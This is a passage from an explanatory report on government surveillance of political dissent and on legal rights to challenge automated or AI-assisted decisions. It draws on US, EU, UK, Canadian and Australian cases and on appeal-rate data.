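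Most people whom ICE finds through ELITE cannot use even this argument. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that immigrants in the country unlawfully generally cannot fight deportation by claiming that the government selected them unfairly. The Court left open a possible exception for outrageous discrimination.

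## Can privately owned systems decide which political dissent is punished?

In March 2025 the US government began arresting students and scholars who were in the country lawfully, because of what they had said and done in protests about the war in Gaza. A government can target its critics in three ways: by searching for speakers with tools it has bought, by turning an existing enforcement system against them, or by making private companies such as banks act for it. In the cases with the fullest evidence so far, officials decided which dissent to punish, and private systems supplied names or carried out orders.

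### From a website to an arrest

On 28 February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable titled "Catch and Revoke" to more than 200 diplomatic posts. It told consular officers to use law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders, including those already in the United States, and to generally revoke the visa of anyone who misused it. A week later Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing unnamed officials, that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. EFF described a plan to review the public accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, but said the plan's full scope was unclear.

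The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and a group of Middle East scholars sued, and the trial that July produced a much more detailed account. Judge William Young's *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (2025) traced the process from the first list of names to the arrests. In early March, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office within ICE, to review the student protesters on Canary Mission, a website he had never heard of. Its anonymous operators publish profiles of people they accuse of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.

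Canary Mission's site listed more than 5,000 people. Hatch's office pulled analysts from counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade work to review them quickly. The analysts also received names from Betar US, a pro-Israel activist group, and from senior officials. But at least 75 percent of the leads came from Canary Mission, according to testimony that both sides accepted in a later case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Memorandum of Decision*, 2026). The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the people they reviewed.

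Another ICE division turned selected reports into letters to the State Department. John Armstrong, the department's senior consular official, could approve revoking a visa. Deporting a permanent resident for lawful speech required Rubio to decide personally that the person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest.

These steps could take only days. Analysts finished their report on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, on 6 March 2025. It listed no criminal history and included an article from Canary Mission. The letter to the State Department followed on 7 March. On 8 March Armstrong recommended deportation, Rubio approved it and agents arrested Khalil. Armstrong had warned Rubio that Homeland Security had found no other ground for removing Khalil. In the case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student who had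 co-written an opinion article, the letter, the recommendation and the visa revocation are all dated 21 March. The Knight Institute, the free speech group that represented the professors, included these documents in its collection *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*.

Young called this review "essentially frictionless." Few of the original names reached senior officials, but those officials approved almost every name that did. Armstrong testified that he had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, and relied on what he considered a common understanding of the word.

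### What AI contributed

Young's account of how the government reached Khalil and Yunseo Chung, another Columbia student, describes people taking every step and mentions no AI tool. The government may still have used AI on other students. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for labor unions, alleges that agencies use automated technologies and AI to monitor noncitizens' posts for disfavored views.

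ICE has tools for this kind of work. In 2023, 404 Media reported that the agency had used software from a company called Giant Oak to search social media for posts "derogatory" to the United States, and that the software scored the people it found from 1 to 100. Vendors can refuse such work, and Anthropic has tried to restrict the use of its models for domestic surveillance. But having a search tool doesn't show that an agency used it to choose a particular student.

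The most important private system in the AAUP case was Canary Mission's list, which was compiled by people. Its operators largely determined whom the analysts looked at, though not whom the government deported, and they owed nobody notice or a hearing. The government later also sought names from the public. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau invited people to send him comments by foreigners who had praised or made light of the killing. The State Department then publicized six visa revocations, quoting what each person had said about Kirk.

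Software could let officials search far more people. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to review one person and works 2,000 hours a year. Reviewing 5,000 people would occupy five analysts for a year. Reviewing a million visa holders would occupy 1,000, roughly the number who write such reports in Hatch's office, and leave them no time to work on smugglers or terrorists. A program that ranks a million accounts overnight would remove this limit, so officials would no longer need a list compiled by someone else.

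### The rulings and the appeals

In September 2025 Young held that noncitizens who are lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens, and that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had set out to chill it. In January 2026 he declared the deportation policy unlawful and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations extra protection. If the government changed a member's immigration status and the member went to court, the judge would presume retaliation unless the government disproved it by clear and convincing evidence, the Knight Institute explained.

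The appeals court suspended that protection while it considered the case. *1st Circ. Asked To Stop Student Removals For Palestine Speech* (Eakin, 2026) reported that both sides had appealed and that in August 2026 the professors asked for an injunction against further enforcement. By late November both sides had filed all their arguments, but the court had not set a hearing date, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* page.

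Stanford University's student newspaper and an anonymous former student challenged the statutory provisions for revoking visas and deporting people on foreign policy grounds. On 28 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* that these provisions are unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech.

In both cases the violation was punishing people for lawful opinions, so a more accurate search tool would not have cured it. Even if a program had correctly identified every student who had criticized Israel, the government would have had no right to punish them for it.

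### Turning tax investigators toward opponents

There is much less evidence about the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials planned to change the IRS to make it easier to open criminal investigations of left-leaning groups. The Intercept, citing the *Journal*, later wrote that the agency's criminal investigation office had already shifted its focus from ordinary tax cheats to such groups. The IRS and Palantir, which supplies the office's main data platform, did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. No court has examined the claim, and the published contracts do not show that anyone used Palantir's software to pick out political opponents.

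In a passage of his ruling that the AAUP quotes, Young warned that if officials could turn an intelligence office against a small group of noncitizens, they could do the same with the audit divisions of the IRS. He did not find that they had used the IRS this way.

The IRS has selected groups by their politics before, using only a list of words. From 2010, its staff gave extra scrutiny to applications for tax-exempt status from groups whose names included "Tea Party" or "Patriots," and some groups waited more than three years for an answer. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration exposed the practice in 2013 and later found that staff had also used terms associated with the left, such as "Progressive" and "Occupy." The IRS apologized to conservative groups in a 2017 settlement.

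Redirecting criminal investigators would be harder to detect. Suppose a data platform finds 400 nonprofits with suspicious payments, half on the left and half on the right, and investigators have enough staff for 40 cases. If a senior official tells them to start with groups on the left, all 40 cases may rest on real evidence, and none of those groups can see that investigators passed over 200 on the right. The software works as it did before. The official made the political choice, and the instruction may never appear in the software.

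Federal law makes it a crime for the president, the vice president and their staff to ask the IRS to audit or investigate a particular taxpayer. This law does more to stop them from asking for an audit of one donor than to stop the agency's own leaders from changing its general priorities.

### Canada's bank freezes

In early 2022, truck drivers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules occupied streets in central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act, and the next day it ordered financial institutions to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the banned protests. Police gave banks names, but the order also required the banks to check whether they held money belonging to anyone taking part. They could freeze accounts without a court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. They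 froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, and released most of them within about a week.

Banks presumably searched their customer databases to find the accounts, but ministers had decided to punish participation and the police had chosen most of the names, so the companies were using software to carry out a human order. This still limited what a protester could do about a mistake. Someone whose card stopped working had no hearing to attend, and a bank employee had little reason to risk breaking the order by releasing the money.

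Two official reviews reached different conclusions. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry that the Emergencies Act requires, concluded with some reluctance in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency. He criticized the lack of a clear way to get an account unfrozen. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that invoking the Act was unreasonable. He found that the ban on assemblies violated freedom of expression, because it covered people who only wanted to stand on Parliament Hill with a placard. He also found that the financial order violated the protection against unreasonable search, because banks had to share customers' information with the police without an adequate objective standard. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026, almost four years after the freezes ended.

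### When officials apply pressure informally

Canada put its order in writing, so the courts could review it. An official can also hint that a company will suffer if it keeps serving an unpopular customer. The customer usually has no constitutional claim against the company, just as Harbor had none against its bank.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a customer may be able to sue an official who coerces a company into dropping it. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court assumed the allegations were true because the case had not reached trial. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize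 a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not coerce companies in order to punish or suppress the group's views. In 2025 a lower court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is to prove that official pressure caused a company's decision. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake to sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the platforms had restricted similar posts before officials contacted them and had often used their own judgment afterward. The users could not link particular restrictions to particular officials closely enough.

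Suppose a platform's software removes 40 posts a day about a protest. After a call from an official, the company adjusts the software, and it removes 60. Twenty of the 60 removals result from the call, so a user who lost a post has a one-in-three chance of having lost it because of government pressure. He can't tell whether he did, because only the company can compare the old and new versions of the software. He can appeal to the platform, but the appeal is normally about whether the post broke the company's rules, not why the company changed the software.

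### People who stay silent

Unlike a welfare recipient whose payments stop by mistake, a student who decides not to attend a protest has no government decision to appeal. The plaintiff whom the court calls Jane Doe in the Stanford case had a profile on Canary Mission, but the government had never acted against her. She stopped attending protests and closed her main social media account. Her only remaining public support for the Palestinian cause was a pair of watermelon earrings, which she could easily take off. Noncitizen writers at the newspaper quit, declined assignments and asked editors to remove old articles.

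The government did not dispute these facts, but they come from people who had chosen to sue, so they don't show how common such silence is. Legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used a larger dataset. Penney examined how often people viewed 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, between January 2012 and August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Views of the 48 articles then fell by nearly 30 percent, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

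Penney counted page views and could not ask readers why they stayed away, so a change in the news could explain part of the drop. Reading about the Taliban also carries different risks from criticizing a government in public. The study supports the claim that people avoid lawful activity when they learn the state is watching, but it doesn't measure how many students would skip a protest for fear of deportation.

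An agency can frighten many people by punishing a few. Young found that this was the aim of the deportations, which officials publicized. More accurate software would not reduce that fear, because critics have more to fear from a program that identifies them reliably. In a benefits program, by contrast, fewer mistakes mean less harm to honest claimants. Few appeals, or even few arrests, could mean either that the system is used with restraint or that people have stopped speaking.

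American courts have been reluctant to hear lawsuits based on fear alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could not challenge the US Army's monitoring of civilian political activity solely on the grounds that its existence discouraged them from speaking. The Stanford plaintiffs had a stronger case because they could point to arrests of people who had said similar things and to officials' promises of more. They would have had much less evidence if the government had monitored students just as closely but kept quiet about it.

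### The argument for monitoring

Governments do need to look for some kinds of speech. A threat of violence is a crime, and so is helping a banned terrorist organization. Foreign governments also run fake political accounts, as Russia did before the 2016 US election. At trial, John Armstrong listed a firebomb attack in Colorado, the Boston Marathon bombing and 9/11 as examples of what can happen when officials like him get these decisions wrong. Hatch said his analysts' task was to look for violence, incitement, support for terrorist organizations and unlawful obstruction. Most of that would be proper work for any security agency, and software may be the only practical way to search so many posts.

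Rubio argued more broadly that a visa holder is a guest, and that if the government would have refused the visa had it known the person's views, it should be able to revoke the visa when it learns them. A State Department spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that there was "zero tolerance" for foreigners who support terrorists. The government has a precedent in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), in which the Supreme Court allowed the deportation of long-term residents for past membership in the Communist Party. Higher courts may therefore resist Young's view that noncitizens have equal speech rights.

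People who favor monitoring have accepted limits on it. In 2021 Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, told immigration officers never to consider a noncitizen's exercise of free speech in enforcement decisions. Under rules the Justice Department published in 2024, FBI agents who warn social media companies about foreign influence campaigns make clear that the companies are free to take no action. Congress required the secretary of state to decide personally before anyone is deported for lawful speech, so that junior officials could not make such decisions routinely.

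That last safeguard gave Khalil little protection. Rubio made the decision himself on the day he received the recommendation, which Armstrong had based entirely on the analysts' report and the accompanying letter. Trump's orders on antisemitism and terrorism also contained assurances about acting lawfully, but Young found that officials still treated protests and opinion articles as support for terrorism. To apply these limits, an analyst needs a definition of "support" that excludes lawful opinion, and Hatch's analysts did not receive one. A program given the same instruction would still need a definition, which the vendor might supply if the system were proprietary.

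## What rights to challenge an automated decision does the law give, and where do they stop?

In the European Union and Britain, people gain extra rights when software makes an important decision about them without real human involvement, so an official's signature on the software's output can change their rights. In the United States, people's rights depend mostly on what the decision takes from them, and much less on whether a clerk or a program made it.

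We can test each country's law on an invented case. Nora Lind is unemployed and receives a state benefit. A vendor's software gives her a fraud risk score of 91 out of 100, and an official signs a letter ending her payments. He signs 240 of these letters in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. He may refuse to sign, but he sees only the score, not what produced it.

### The EU's rule on automated decisions

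Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this as a general ban, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The CJEU's reading of EU law binds national courts.

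The ban has three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards. Governments will normally rely on legal authorization, and the GDPR's introduction mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. The judges in *SCHUFA* held that the safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own side and to challenge the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political opinions.

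Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover many decisions in which an official adopts the software's output, though a token signature is probably not enough to escape it. The National Law Review advises companies that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as meaningful human intervention. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* recounts that Amsterdam's Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber's dismissal of drivers, partly because the employees involved did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome. Nora could make the same argument about an official who has two minutes and no explanation of the score, but she would first have to find out how he works, and her letter is unlikely to include that.

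### When a score counts as a decision

She can also draw an argument from *SCHUFA*, a case about a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

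The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Houston's teachers had a similar problem because neither they nor the school district could check SAS's calculations.

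How far this reasoning applies to government is less certain. SCHUFA scored people on its own account, while an agency's vendor often processes data only on the agency's instructions, as Palantir did in the FCA's trial. The agency is then legally responsible for both the score and the letter. Nora could argue that the score still settled her case, but the agency would reply that the judges were closing a gap that arises when responsibility is split between two organizations, and that here only one is responsible. She would also need evidence of how often officials depart from the score. Her case would be much stronger if they had rejected 3 of the last 5,000 recommendations than if they had rejected 1,500.

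### Explanations and trade secrets

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, later sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not properly explained the assessment, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling, and CK had to sue again.

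The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. The firm might instead tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Nora, for example, might be told that her score would have been 38 if the software had not linked her to a second address. If she had never lived there, she would know to dispute that link.

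Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from explaining more, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the judges rejected that rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may still see only part of the material, and the explanation she gets won't necessarily let an expert recalculate her score or test whether the model gives too much weight to an address.

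This right to an explanation also depends on Article 22. If a person really made the decision, the agency can argue that it does not have to explain the software's logic. National law may fill this gap. In France, people can ask for the main rules of an algorithm that officials used in a decision about them, even if a person made the final choice. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that officials may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control.

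### The fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 through automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the CNIL, the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch on the case. Uber's software suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and, in some cases permanently, for low customer ratings. These suspensions stopped drivers from earning money through Uber, and the Dutch authority found no human intervention in the decisions.

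The fine came to almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). A company spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said Uber's policies included human reviews, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The appeal may therefore depend partly on what those reviews involved.

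The case concerned a company's decisions about people who worked through its platform, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a government. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies at all. A regulator can still order a public body to stop using a system, which might help Nora more than a fine paid to the treasury. She might wait a long time, though. The fine came six years after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in 2020.

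### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions, including those not made solely by a machine. The right applies when an organization has used the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects a person and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An annex to the Act lists the systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Nora could therefore ask for an explanation even if the official had spent an hour on her file.

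Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether it also postponed Article 86. The European Commission's proposal delayed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Under that wording, Nora could already use Article 86. But one of the delayed sections contains the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk," so an agency could argue that no listed system has that status yet.

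Even when it applies in full, Article 86 gives Nora a right to an explanation but not to an appeal. It also won't cover much of the software that tax authorities and financial regulators use. According to the Act's introduction, the law enforcement category does not include systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative work, or systems that financial intelligence units use for administrative work under money-laundering law.

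### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, reproduces the reasoning for the Article 22 change. The proposal would have removed an objection companies sometimes face, that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could make the decision. It would also have presented automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, whereas the current article starts from a right not to face them.

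National governments seem to have resisted changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, found that those changes appeared to have been dropped from the Council's draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's summary of it, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to the article. The text could still change in talks with the European Parliament, which will start once its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The argument over contracts matters more to banks and employers than to Nora, because a benefits agency would normally rely on a statute.

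### Britain's new articles

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement." Article 22B keeps tight limits on such decisions when they use sensitive data. Other solely automated decisions no longer need a contract, consent or a specific authorizing law. A public body can make them as part of its ordinary functions if it follows Article 22C.

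Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has required whoever automates a decision to tell the person affected about it, let them respond to and challenge it, and involve a human if they ask. But these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government can change which decisions are covered without a new act of Parliament.

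A British benefits tool shows how uncertain the boundary between automated and human decisions is. The Department for Work and Pensions uses software that matches some claims for employment and support allowance with similar profiles, and an employee then reviews the case and decides. In its own risk assessment, the department recognized that staff might simply accept the match, according to a Computer Weekly opinion piece written while the 2025 law was still a bill. If staff do so, claimants should get the Article 22C safeguards, but the department is unlikely to offer them while it regards the review as real.

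### The duty to inquire

British judges can also ask whether an official had good enough reasons to trust the software. The test comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils before the school year began. The education secretary ordered it to drop the plan because he thought there was too little time, especially as teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it, and this minister had not found out whether the council could choose pupils without the teachers.

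Huq argues that if an official relies heavily on an AI recommendation, reasonable steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. At one regulator, only 14 percent of the software's flags were correct. An official who acted on those flags without asking about the error rate would have missed something central to the decision.

But the duty is not demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and has suggested closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the information a rational official needs already depends on how heavily he relies on the system. On either view, Nora would have to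 seek judicial review, and winning would normally get her a new decision, not the benefit itself.

A claim based on equality law may be stronger. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the police force had not done enough to check whether its face-matching software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The court found no clear evidence of bias, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to check for it, and that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse them from that duty.

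### The United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. If a statute entitles Nora to the benefit, the Constitution requires notice, reasons and a chance to be heard, and courts use the *Mathews* test to decide how much procedure she gets. She keeps these rights even if an official signs the decision, but she cannot object to it merely because a machine made it.

Administrative law gives Nora further arguments if a federal agency made the decision. Courts can set aside a final decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges assess the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not reasons it offers later. An official who wrote only that Nora scored 91 would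 have given a poor explanation, and the vendor's engineer could not make up for it by explaining the score in court.

States have similar laws. Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities needed, then switched to an algorithm that cut many people's hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of it. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was wrong. But an agency that loses this way can publish a proper notice and adopt the same algorithm again.

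Newer state laws on government software mostly require disclosure. A 2023 Connecticut law requires agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for unlawful discrimination. Since January 2026, Texas has required agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included a right to appeal some adverse AI decisions, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. Idaho's 2019 law goes furthest in limiting secrecy, but it covers only software that scores defendants before trial, not software used in benefits cases. The records behind the scoring software must be open to the public, and a vendor cannot use trade secrecy to withhold them from a defendant.

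### Canada and Australia

Canada's federal government has the clearest rules for software that assists officials. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which departments have had to follow since 2020, covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it. It must also tell people that it uses automation, explain decisions to them and tell them about any way to challenge the result. If the system has a high potential impact, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems.

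These duties would apply to Nora's letter however long the official spent on it. But the directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, so a breach does not by itself give her a claim in court. She could ask a judge to decide whether the refusal was reasonable. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of a processing tool called Chinook. The Federal Court accepted that an officer had made the decision and applied the usual test, which it said the involvement of AI would not change. Quebec's own statute gives people reasons and a chance to speak to an employee who can review the decision, but only if a public body made it exclusively by automated means.

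Australia lets people ask an independent tribunal to reconsider many benefit decisions on their merits, though Robodebt showed that this did little to help most recipients. A different problem arose in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer used a template system to produce a letter that appeared to let Pintarich settle a debt for about A$839,000 without further interest, but the tax office later refused to honor it. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a legal decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest. Parliament can avoid this result by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision, as several Australian statutes do.

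The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review and independent scrutiny of the software's rules. The government consulted on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use software to make, or to assist with substantially and directly. Nora could learn from such a policy that the agency scores people, but not what her own score was or why.

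### Exemptions for police, tax and security

Many of these rights weaken when the state investigates wrongdoing. Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive rather than the GDPR. The directive lets national law authorize fully automated police decisions if people can at least obtain human intervention. National security is outside EU data protection law. The GDPR also allows countries to restrict rights, including those under Article 22, where this is necessary and proportionate for purposes such as taxation, social security or regulatory inspections. A financial regulator may therefore have a lawful reason to tell a trader less than SCHUFA must tell a borrower.

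British police can withhold the new safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, a public body that uses risk scores to collect tax or detect benefit fraud also need not reveal someone's classification if doing so would stop the system from working effectively. In the United States, the Privacy Act lets people see and correct many federal records about them, but agencies can exempt investigative files. Canada's directive does not cover national security systems.

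These exemptions make it harder for suspects to evade the software, but that is a weaker reason for them once the agency has accused someone. Nora already knows she is under suspicion, and she needs to know about the second address to deny that it is hers.

### The signed score in five legal systems

If the official had used the same score only to select Nora for investigation, her payments would not have changed yet. The table compares that choice with the letter that ended her benefit.

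| | The official ends Nora's benefit | The official only opens an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Appeal under national law. Article 22 also applies if the signature is a formality, and *SCHUFA* may help if officials rely strongly on the score. | Probably no right to challenge it, unless the investigation itself affects her significantly. |
| **UK** | Benefits appeal. Article 22C applies only without meaningful human involvement. A court can also review the official's inquiries. | Usually no appeal, and the agency may be able to withhold the score. |
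| **US** | Notice, reasons and a hearing, however the official reached the decision. | Normally nothing to appeal. |
| **Canada** | Benefits appeal or judicial review. The federal directive also requires notice and an explanation. | The directive may require an impact assessment, but it gives her no appeal. |
| **Australia** | A tribunal can usually reconsider the decision on its merits. | Normally nothing for the tribunal to reconsider. |

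Nora can contest the loss of her benefit in all five places. But in the EU and Britain, the agency can avoid the special rules on automation by giving the official enough time and information to make his review meaningful. That would help her if he used the time well. At ten minutes a letter, though, he could sign only 48 a day, and the agency would have to pay five officials to do what one can do at two minutes a letter. Leaving him with two minutes would save the extra salaries, but the agency would risk somebody proving that his review wasn't meaningful.

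A business may have fewer rights than Nora. Data protection law covers living people, so if Harbor Remittance is a company, it cannot use Article 22 or ask for the kind of explanation that CK won in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If its owner ran the shop in her own name, she could try to do both. As a company, Harbor must rely on ordinary administrative law, which normally means waiting until the regulator fines it before it can bring a challenge.

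## How well do appeals and human review correct automated errors?

Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 10,000 of them wrong. If 5 percent of the people affected by those errors appeal, the agency hears 500 appeals. If 60 percent succeed, appeals correct 300 errors, or 3 percent of the total. The faulty rule stays in the software and produces another 10,000 errors the next year.

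An agency can grant most appeals and still leave most of its errors uncorrected, because few of the people it wrongs appeal. If all 500 people who appealed won, the agency would still correct only 5 percent of its errors. If 20 percent of the people it wronged appealed and 60 percent of them won, it would correct 1,200 errors, or 12 percent.

### Appeal rates in practice

Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to run health plans, mainly for older people, and the insurers often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals fully or partly succeeded. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9 percent of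 all denials.

Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. If appeals against them would have succeeded as often as the appeals that were filed, about 2.9 million wrong denials went uncorrected. The number is probably lower, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the request, since a doctor may send records that were missing the first time. The figures include denials by employees as well as by software.

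Success rates differ between programs. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses 2025 data from a different set of insurers, found that 67 percent of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage and 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private companies. Appeals were rare in these programs too. In credit reporting, Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) puts disputes at about 8 million a year among 200 million American consumers, or 4 percent. That share includes consumers with no errors in their files, but it suggests that 5 percent is a reasonable guess for the invented agency.

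### Missouri's food assistance line

People can also lose benefits without anyone misjudging their eligibility. Missouri requires an interview from everyone who applies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), and most applicants have to phone a call center to do it. If they haven't completed the interview within 30 days, the state automatically denies the application, even if they tried to call and couldn't get through. KCUR (2024), a public radio station in Kansas City, reported that the average wait on the interview line was over an hour in late 2023, and that missed interviews accounted for around half of all SNAP denials.

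An appeals officer who checked one of these files would correctly find that the applicant had not completed an interview. The software had applied the 30-day rule as written. The queue was at fault, but it did not appear in the file.

Mary Holmes, other applicants and the advocacy group Empower Missouri sued the head of the state's social services department in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri. Holmes had called three times in a week, and Andrew Dallas ten times in three days. In May 2024 Judge Douglas Harpool ruled for them in *Holmes v. Knodell* and wrote that the denials were "not based on the applicant's eligibility" but on the department's inadequate process.

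Accounts differ on the legal basis for the Missouri SNAP ruling. NCLEJ's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes violations of federal SNAP law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) write that the court found the call center violated due process, and they believe the ruling is the first of its kind.

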